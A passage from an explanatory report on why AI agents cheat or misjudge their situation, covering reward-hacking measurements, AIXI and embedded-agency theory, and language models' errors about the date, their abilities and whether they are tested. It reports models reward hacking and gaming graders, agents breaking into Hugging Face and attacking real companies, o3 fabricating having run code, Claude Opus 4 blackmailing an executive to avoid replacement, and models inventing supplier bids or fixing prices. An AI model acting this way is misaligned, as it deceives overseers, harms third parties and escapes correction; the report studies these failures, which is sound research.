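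If that were the whole explanation, telling the model the rules should stop it. METR tried four additions to one task's instructions, with 20 runs each. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
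| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between rows could easily be due to chance, so the 95% doesn't show that the first addition made things worse. But if o3 had only been unaware of the rules, the additions should have come close to eliminating the cheating, and none did. METR concedes that the medical scenario was somewhat contrived, and that o3 might behave differently if it believed something real was at stake.

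This task was also unusually likely to elicit cheating. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function. METR knows of only one person who cheated in this way on its tasks, although it paid the people it hired more for higher scores.

Some of METR's cases show signs of both misreading and specification gaming. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. It had a false belief about its environment, but if corrected, it would only have learned that this cheat wouldn't work. METR counted these runs as reward hacking because the habit looked like one learned in training. METR excluded another task from its count because models kept using operations the instructions prohibited, and it couldn't tell whether they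 were breaking the rule for a better score or had forgotten it.

### Evidence from 2026

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a less clear-cut result about what models know. In its security tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI counts any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, whatever the model intended. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI says could be a genuine misunderstanding.

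Security tests may produce more honest mistakes than METR's programming tasks. In a security test, the model has to hack something, so it must work out which hacking is acceptable. In METR's tasks, hardly anyone would think that copying the scorer's answer is a way to write a fast program. But a model that has cheated may also say its action was allowed because that is the more acceptable answer. AISI found that models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, which leaves no earlier record to compare with the later answer. In some runs, though, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

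Rogero collects other measurements from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at fixing software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as finding a known solution instead of working one out. Study results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more often.

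These figures measure behaviour, some of which could be innocent. Looking up a published fix is normal for a programmer, and a model could reasonably think it was allowed unless the instructions prohibited it. Another study in Rogero's review found that models' reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, and that models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. This framing could be a sincere mistake or a justification for something the model was going to do anyway.

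### Changing what a model believes

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, comes close to running the two-question test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model does what its developers intend or what it thinks will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two usually coincide, so watching the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't answer the question.

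The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers kept these claims out of the instructions because the model might have disbelieved them or treated them as a test. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were early and late versions from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

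| Beliefs the documents were meant to instil | Early version breaks the promise | Late version breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version went against the leadership's stated preference in both rows. A model trying to please its developers but misreading them would have kept its promise far more often in the first row, where the documents stated that the developers valued honesty. The gap was much smaller in the early version, which suggests that further training had made the model more responsive to its grader. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

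The experiment also exposes a weakness in the first question of the test. Suppose a model like the late version wrongly believes that its grader rewards cheating. Correcting that belief would make the model behave well, so its cheating would look like misreading. But it would behave well only while the grader rewarded what the developers wanted. For the cheating to count as misreading, correcting the model's belief about what people want must make it behave well, even when its grader rewards something else. The wider dispute about understanding and motivation includes how often systems that understand people would still fail this stricter test.

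In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. They were wrong about part of how the scorer worked, but they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so correcting their mistake about the scorer would not have told them anything new about what OpenAI wanted.

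The test is harder to apply when the stated false belief would, if true, make the action acceptable, as with the Claude models that attacked real companies after concluding that these were part of an exercise. A model that sincerely believed this would have stopped if it had known the companies were real, but one that adopted the belief because it allowed the attack to continue might not have.

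## Why is it hard for an agent to model itself and its world?

To tell whether a server is real or part of an exercise, an agent needs a model of the world that includes itself. AIXI, the best-known mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, doesn't have one. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It has unlimited computing power and starts with no knowledge of its environment. At each step it sends an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.

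AIXI considers every program that could turn its actions into its percepts, and treats each one as a hypothesis about the environment. A program *p* that is ℓ(p) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so simpler programs count for more. The probability of percepts e₁…eₜ following actions a₁…aₜ is then, up to a constant factor,

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that outputs e₁…eₜ when given a₁…aₜ

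If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit everything AIXI has observed so far, AIXI gives the first eight times the weight of the second. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose well later.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. They call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because it assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite how it chooses actions.

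AIXI also can't appear in any of its own hypotheses. A computer can run, or at least approximate, each hypothesis, but AIXI has to weigh all of them at once, which is harder to compute than any single one. If two AIXI agents met, each would be part of the other's environment, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the true environment would be missing from both agents' hypotheses. Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't help. A version called AIXItl considers only programs up to *l* bits long that run for at most *t* steps, but it needs roughly t · 2^l steps itself. With *l* = 20, that is about a million times as many steps as it allows any hypothesis.

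### The anvil

Suppose AIXI controls a laboratory robot and is deciding whether to drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXI has no sound way to learn that this would end its experience. It could learn a lot about its hardware, but it would still assume that its future actions will follow from its memories in the usual way. If dust on the camera had often blurred its view, it might expect to see better once the camera was smashed.

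Some hypotheses can represent an ending. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, because the interaction may stop. *The Problem with AIXI* considers adding programs that halt, but argues that AIXI would still give them too little weight, because for any program that stops when the anvil falls, a simpler one fits the same history and carries on.

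Suppose a rule in which AIXI's rewards stop after it drops the anvil takes 20 more bits to write than one in which they continue. AIXI then treats continuing as 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely. It earns 0.5 points a step and has 1,000 steps left, so it would lose 500 points if the rewards stopped. It also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to the drop doubling its rewards, and otherwise expects no change. The expected gain is 0.5 points and the expected loss is about 0.0005 points, so it drops the anvil.

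More ordinary experience doesn't correct this, because both programs predict that experience equally well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. AIXI can get direct evidence about what happens when it drops the anvil only by dropping it, and then it can't use the evidence.

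### Can it learn from smaller injuries?

Hutter suggested that a person could train AIXI by watching it and pressing a reward or punishment button. The trainer could punish it a little as it reached for the anvil, and a system so good at prediction should soon learn to stay away. Bensinger has three objections. AIXI would learn what its trainer considers dangerous, so it wouldn't avoid a danger she was unlikely to notice. Small punishments also wouldn't deter it if it suspected a large reward would follow them. And it might work out that the punishments come from her hand on the button, then try the anvil when she was out of the room.

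A commenter on Bensinger's post suggested that AIXI could get better evidence by running on several machines in different cities that share their data. Each time one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn to protect the remaining machines without a concept of death, because losing them all would look like a worse case of something it had already seen. This seems a good answer for losses that come in stages, but it doesn't cover damage that changes how AIXI reasons. The commenter conceded that AIXI might still act irrationally about, for example, cutting the cables between its machines.

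Another commenter said that his children would have been maimed or killed by mistakes like the anvil if their parents hadn't watched them. Any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal first mistake, so part of the problem isn't specific to AIXI. But a person can see someone else die and conclude that the same could happen to her, because she thinks she is the same kind of thing. AIXI has no reason to make that inference. A language model can read about other language models, though it still makes mistakes about itself. In the same discussion, Bensinger accepted that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually developed a concept of death.

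He prefers an agent that looks for the simplest world in which something like itself would receive its data. To do this, the agent needs "bridge hypotheses", which are revisable beliefs about how its own computations correspond to physical events. He admits that this proposal is informal and could have flaws of its own.

### Putting the agent inside the world

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays his world like a video game, with Emmy, who lives in hers. AIXI is a good model of Alexei. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so she has to reason about a world that contains her own reasoning.

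A program that can request a prediction of its own output and then do the opposite creates a paradox, because any prediction would be wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) develops a way to avoid this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program's probability of outputting 1 is above some number, even if that program consults the same oracle.

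A program could ask an oracle whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be false. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the oracle may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the number in the question. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so a random answer is allowed.

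Researchers used these oracles to build reflective AIXI, which is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. It can therefore consider a world that contains an agent of its own kind. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. In the anvil example, it would still have to learn which computer it runs on.

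Later versions change how the agent treats its own actions:

- Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own way of choosing as well as about its environment. It predicts what it will do later and plans only one step ahead. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to supply the hypotheses it needs. But Wyeth and Hutter note that it assumes the agent and the environment are independent, so it has no direct way to infer from a crack in its circuit board that it will start choosing differently.
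- Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, drops that assumption and predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence. They prove that it can fail even in a world that simply repeats each action back to it, if an adversary picks the actions. A standard rescaling of its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions itself.

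Vanessa Kosoy's work builds less directly on AIXI. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. She and Alex Appel have extended it to agents that are part of the physical world.

### The delusion box

Even with a correct model of itself, AIXI would have another problem, because it maximizes a reward signal that is part of its own input. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an agent would do if it could rewrite its inputs. In their model, every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent, and the agent writes the box's program. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau compared four agents built like AIXI but with different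 goals.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal | Shows itself the goal being met |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Avoids relying on it, because its own program can't teach it much |

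The calculation for the reinforcement-learning agent is short. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being there, and r̄ its average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the box is there and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since it earns 1 whenever the box works. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

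If it normally earns 0.5, this means once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

Despite the name, this agent may know exactly what is going on, because it can change the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone. Accurate beliefs wouldn't stop it, so by the test that separates misreading from specification gaming, its objective is at fault. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, can no longer observe the world accurately, because they have to replace their observations with invented ones.

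Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because a change to its code could end its reward. This agent would avoid the anvil, but its observations include its own code, which gives it much of what AIXI lacks. An outside computer runs the code, so the agent is only partly inside its world. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than theorems.

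They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Such an agent would be poorly suited to housework, though, because it would have no reason to clean a kitchen once it knew how dirty the kitchen was.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box because Ring and Orseau defined its goal in terms of observations alone. Suppose one robot gets 1 point if the kitchen looks clean to it, another gets 1 point if the kitchen is clean, and either robot loses 0.3 points for cleaning. The first robot gets 1 point from using the box and 0.7 from cleaning, so it uses the box. The second predicts that the box would leave the kitchen dirty, so it expects 0 points from the box and 0.7 from cleaning, and it cleans.

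In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard advocates goals that score the state of the world in a model the agent infers from its observations. He acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

### When the model changes

A goal defined on an agent's model can also stop making sense when the agent improves that model, as a good agent does. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the things and states in an agent's model its ontology. The agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. AIXI avoids this because its goal concerns only its inputs, which keep the same form whatever it learns about physics. But de Blanc finds that solution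 unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it.

The standard example is an agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The tutorial *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent whose model treats each atom as a basic object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and whose goal counts type-6 objects bonded to four others. The agent then learns from experiments that atoms have nuclei.

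What the agent does next depends on which hypotheses the programmers allowed. If it can consider only universes of indivisible atoms, the simplest one that fits its observations may contain a gigantic computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. If it can consider nuclear physics, a universe of that kind contains no type-6 objects, so its goal returns zero whatever it does. Even if the agent were 99.9999% sure that nuclear physics was true, the one-in-a-million chance that it was false would determine all its choices.

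The programmers would want the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons. It would also have to decide whether an atom with six protons and eight neutrons counts. Arbital's definition allows any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it. The agent could ask its programmers if it can still identify them. But if its goal system defines programmers as things made of basic atoms, then once it discovers that atoms have parts, nothing in its model fits that definition. An agent could also run into this problem long before it discovers new physics, by switching to a more efficient way of representing what it already knows.

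### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposed a way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. For each state s₁ of the new model, the agent works out a probability φ(s₀ | s₁) that it corresponds to state s₀ of the old one. The new score is the average of the old scores:

U₁(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) · U₀(s₀), summed over every old state s₀

To find φ, the agent also builds a translation in the other direction and adjusts both to make the two models match as closely as possible. Translating a state, predicting the effect of an action in the other model, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect in the original model. The two models should also predict similar observations. De Blanc measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

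He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

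The answer is less obvious if the original goal was to stand in the third position from the left. The same translation gives the new third position a score of about 0.5 and the new fourth position a score of 1, so the agent would stand in the fourth, in effect treating "third" as "next to the right-hand end". The designer may have meant that, but the method can't take her intentions into account because it compares only the structure of the two models.

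De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models that have a finite number of states and share the same actions and observations, and the calculation becomes impractical for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or new sensors. Matching atoms to quantum fields would be far harder than matching one corridor to another.

### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent can at least inspect both models. When a machine serves a person, one of the models is in the person's head, and the machine can observe only what the person says and does. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables in their models of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in the machine's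 model.

His first example has the same flaw as ratings from someone who sees only part of an agent's work. An AI asks a person to rank pictures of possible worlds, and she marks down only those where she notices mass graves. The AI may then infer that she wants killings kept out of the news. Asking her to rank its actions instead wouldn't solve this, because she can't predict all their effects. The AI also can't learn from her behaviour how much she values the happiness of people her choices will never affect.

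The mismatch is worst when a person values something that doesn't exist. Suppose a widower tells his household robot to leave the hall light on for his wife's ghost. He wants the ghost to be at peace, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that it was. If the robot plans with his model of the world, it shares his mistakes, and might turn down a repair to the house because the work would disturb the ghost. If the robot uses its own model, which contains no ghosts, his wish refers to nothing in that model, so the robot has no reason to leave the light on.

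Many cases should be easier than this one. Wentworth points out that trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Even a machine with a very different model of the world would therefore have a reason to recognise the pattern. He thinks at least some of the things people value have similar counterparts in a machine's model, but no one has a general method for finding these counterparts or for recognising when none exists.

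One reply to his post questions whether researchers should impose a method at all. People already have ways of coping when something they value turns out not to exist, and the reply suggests that a machine should learn which of these they would endorse on reflection. The widower might decide that the light was for his own comfort and want to keep it on. To follow this suggestion, the robot would have to predict how he would change his mind about ghosts, again from what he says and does.

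## What do language models get wrong about themselves?

Unlike AIXI, a language model can consider the possibility that it is a computer program, because its training text includes a great deal about language models. But developers collect that text before the model exists, so what it says about language models describes older systems, and most of the text is by people writing about people. The finished model is used later, when it can observe the world only through its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process at once. The window holds its instructions, the conversation so far and whatever its tools return.

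A language model has to infer from its context the date, which tools it has, what it may do with them and how much it can do. It also has to judge whether real people are reading its messages and whether its actions have real consequences. When the context doesn't answer one of these questions, the model relies on its training, which often suggests an answer that would be right for a person or an earlier model.

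### The wrong year

Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2025, its developer releases it that December, and people use it evenly over the following year. The true date is then 6 to 18 months after the text ends, and 12 months on average, so a model that assumes it is still June 2025 will always guess too early. It may also place the end of its training text too early, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, which leaves the last few months thinly covered when the text is collected.

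In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a session in which Google's Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news from that year, it accused him of trying to trick it. He had forgotten to switch on its web search, and once he turned it on, the model agreed that the year was 2025.

A model's refusal to believe that it is 2025 can follow from its starting assumptions. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to the year being 2025, and thinks that in any earlier year there would be a 20% chance of a user showing it convincing fake articles. After it sees the user's articles, its confidence that it is 2025 rises only to about 5%. If it instead finds the same articles through its own search, and thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has faked those, its confidence rises to 91%. A model that suspects a trick can explain away almost anything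 a user shows it, so the main cause of its error is the starting figure of 1%.

Developers can also put recent facts into the context, though this only covers events that somebody thought to list. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced part of the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, which describe a suspension and some export controls that came after the model's training text ended. According to the instructions, the model knows about these events only from the notice and should search for newer information when it can.

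### Code on a laptop

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code during the tests. The model often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation it said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the results into its answer. It also tended to defend such claims when users questioned them.

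Two habits could have combined to produce o3's claim that it ran code on a laptop. OpenAI built o3 to use tools, including Python, while reasoning, so a version without tools was in an unfamiliar situation. The laptop probably comes from human writing, since a programmer who gave the same answer might well have run the code on one. o3 also told one user that it had needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Users wouldn't be more pleased to hear that the work had been slow, so o3 seems to have been filling in details for a human character.

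The claim to have run code is more suspicious, because it makes an answer look checked. A rater who can't see whether the code ran may reward the claim, as in Lang and colleagues' analysis of raters who see only part of the work. Another cause, according to Transluce, is that models in this series lose their earlier chain of thought as a conversation continues. When a user asks o3 how it got an answer, it may have no record to consult. Without one, it has to produce a plausible account, as Cursor did after deleting the PocketOS database.

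### A shopkeeper in a blazer

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, included the sentence "You are the owner of a vending machine." Claudius could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Slack, the company's workplace chat system.

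On 31 March, according to The Decoder, Claudius described a business deal with a nonexistent Sarah from Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, Claudius threatened to change suppliers. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in *The Simpsons*. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders personally, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

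When Anthropic's staff told Claudius that a language model could do none of this, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team, PC Gamer reports. It then described a meeting with the team that never took place, where it said somebody had explained that it only thought it was human because of an April Fool's prank. After that it went back to running the shop. Claudius gave up the false belief that it was human only by adopting another, that somebody else's prank had caused the first.

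Claudius gained nothing from its claim about the blazer, which only promised customers something it couldn't do, so the claim looks like an honest mistake. The April Fool's story is more convenient because it excuses the mistake. Vending machine owners are people, so the instructions may have encouraged the same human role-playing as in o3's case. KnowTechie mentions two other suspected causes: the model had false information about the Slack channel, and it had been running for days. All of these explanations are guesses about a single episode.

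In the second phase of the experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5) ran a shop that mostly avoided losing money by the end. The reported errors concern authority more than identity. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to message the thieves, though nobody knew who they were, and tried to hire the staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. At the end of a vote on a name for the software agent that managed it, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive.

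The improvement can't all be due to better models, because Anthropic also added tools and customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them, so that it relied less on assumptions about what it could do. The managing agent, which used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, helped much less. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it.

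### A late delivery

Andon Labs had already studied a simulated version of the same job. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model ordered stock by email and directed a second agent that could fill the machine and collect the cash. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once, for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
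|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

The breakdowns usually began with the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the model assumed the goods had arrived, though they might come later that day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, and that agent reported errors because there was nothing to stock. The model only had to wait for the email confirming delivery, or check again in the afternoon.

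In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model searched for a support team that didn't exist. It also believed the business would fail after 10 days without sales, but the actual rule was 10 consecutive days of being unable to pay the $2 daily fee. It wrote to imaginary executives and then declared the business closed. When the charges continued, it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime. By its own count it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

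Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. o3-mini looked for someone to resolve the problem, and later began typing its tools' names instead of calling them, so it could not act for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku had checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

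The first error would have corrected itself within hours. It lasted because the models stopped checking, and probably also because each message they wrote became part of the context for the next one. After several emails announcing the closure, Sonnet's context contained more text about the business closing than about a late delivery. Backlund and Petersson found little support for the simpler explanation that the models had run out of memory. Sales often stopped long after the memory was full, and the correlation between the two times was only 0.17. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of messages, when it noticed that a delivery email that had been in its inbox the whole time was dated after its failed attempt to restock.

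These models are now several generations old. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor with dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the money left at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but in a run against competitors, so the two amounts may not be comparable. A model that averages this much is unlikely to close its business because of a late delivery. But Opus 5 earned the money partly by inventing bids from suppliers, which is hard to explain as confusion.

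### Predicting its own success

A model about to start a task also needs to estimate whether it can finish. Researchers check such estimates in two ways. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance. It discriminates well if it gives higher chances to the tasks it goes on to complete. Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance on each of 50 tasks and completes 35, then gives itself an 80% chance on each of another 50 and completes 20. It is badly overconfident, because it expected 85 successes and had 55. But its estimates were still higher for the easier set, so somebody who knew its record could correct them.

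In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, though most predicted their successes better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went on. Overconfidence is a problem at that stage because an agent partway through a task has to decide whether to continue, ask for help or stop.

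Models can also underestimate themselves. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked how much of its context window remained but consistently underestimated the amount, giving very precise figures that were wrong (Fortune, 2025). When it estimated that it was running out, it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even though it had plenty of room left. More experience of the same kind wouldn't fix an error like this, but showing the model the true figure might.

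The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier and broader test of what models know about themselves. Its more than 13,000 questions require a model to give facts about itself, predict its own behaviour, or judge whether a piece of text comes from a test or from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

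### Two ways to be wrong about a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement about whether it is being tested, and the model can mistake a test for real use or real use for a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models tell the two apart, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real conversations. If one test and one real case are picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People do so 92% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

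A model's accuracy at telling tests from real use doesn't show how often it will be wrong in practice, because real use is far more common than testing. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, and that one session in 1,000 is a test. In a million sessions, it correctly identifies 900 tests and wrongly labels 49,950 real sessions as tests. Fewer than 2% of the sessions it labels as tests are tests. A model that learned about tests mainly by being tested would have no basis for predicting so many false positives.

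Mistaking real use for a test is more dangerous than the reverse, because the model may treat real harm as pretend. Claude models did this when they attacked real companies during cybersecurity exercises. A model that mistakes a test for real use shows researchers how it would normally behave.

### "This is simulated" and "this is a test of me"

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) separate two beliefs that researchers often treat as one. They simulate a company where five AI assistants arrange who will do which task, with one assistant for each of four employees and one for their manager. Two employees have privately refused to work with a colleague called Bob, and their assistants are under pressure to explain why without revealing the secret.

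Taraz and colleagues had a language model classify the assistants' reasoning. An assistant "suspects an eval" if it treats the situation, the people or the data as made up. If it notices only that something about how the environment runs is artificial, it is "simulation-aware". Most of the simulation-aware reasoning was about the clock, which moved forward each time an assistant used a tool. One assistant worked out that it could pass four minutes by checking for messages 48 times.

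The sorting needed a further check because the assistants often reasoned about being AI systems, or about their colleagues' messages coming from other AI systems, and both were true inside the story. Of the 3,768 sentences that at first seemed to step outside the story, only 38% did. The table gives the results for seven open-weight models, with 50 assistants each.

| Model | Suspects an eval | Simulation-aware only |
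|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 74% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 18% | 4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 4% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2% | 6% |
| All | 26% | 11% |

GLM 5.3 hardly ever suspected a test, but a single rate of "awareness" would put it at 40% and make it look about half as suspicious as the DeepSeek models. Suspicion also varied by role, even though every assistant in a run used the same model. The assistant chairing the discussion suspected a test in 26 of 70 runs, and the manager's assistant did in 11.

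The company was simulated, so every suspicion was correct and the experiment can't give a false-alarm rate. The 26% is also a minimum for detection, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The assistants took odd timestamps and strange details as signs that somebody had written the scenario, but real workplaces have plenty of both, so these cues would mislead a model there.

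### What a model does with the belief

A model that believes its world is simulated could excuse behaving badly on the grounds that its actions hurt nobody, but believing that it is being tested gives it a reason to behave well, because it thinks someone is watching.

Language models may behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 7% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. This comparison can't show that the belief caused the difference, because a model that has already decided on blackmail may be less likely to write that it is being tested.

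Andon Labs reports in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then fixed prices and called it market stabilisation. In another passage, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The customers were indeed simulated, so Fable 5 hadn't misread its situation. But it had also written that the simulation didn't excuse price-fixing, so it seems to have used the simulation as an excuse when that was convenient.

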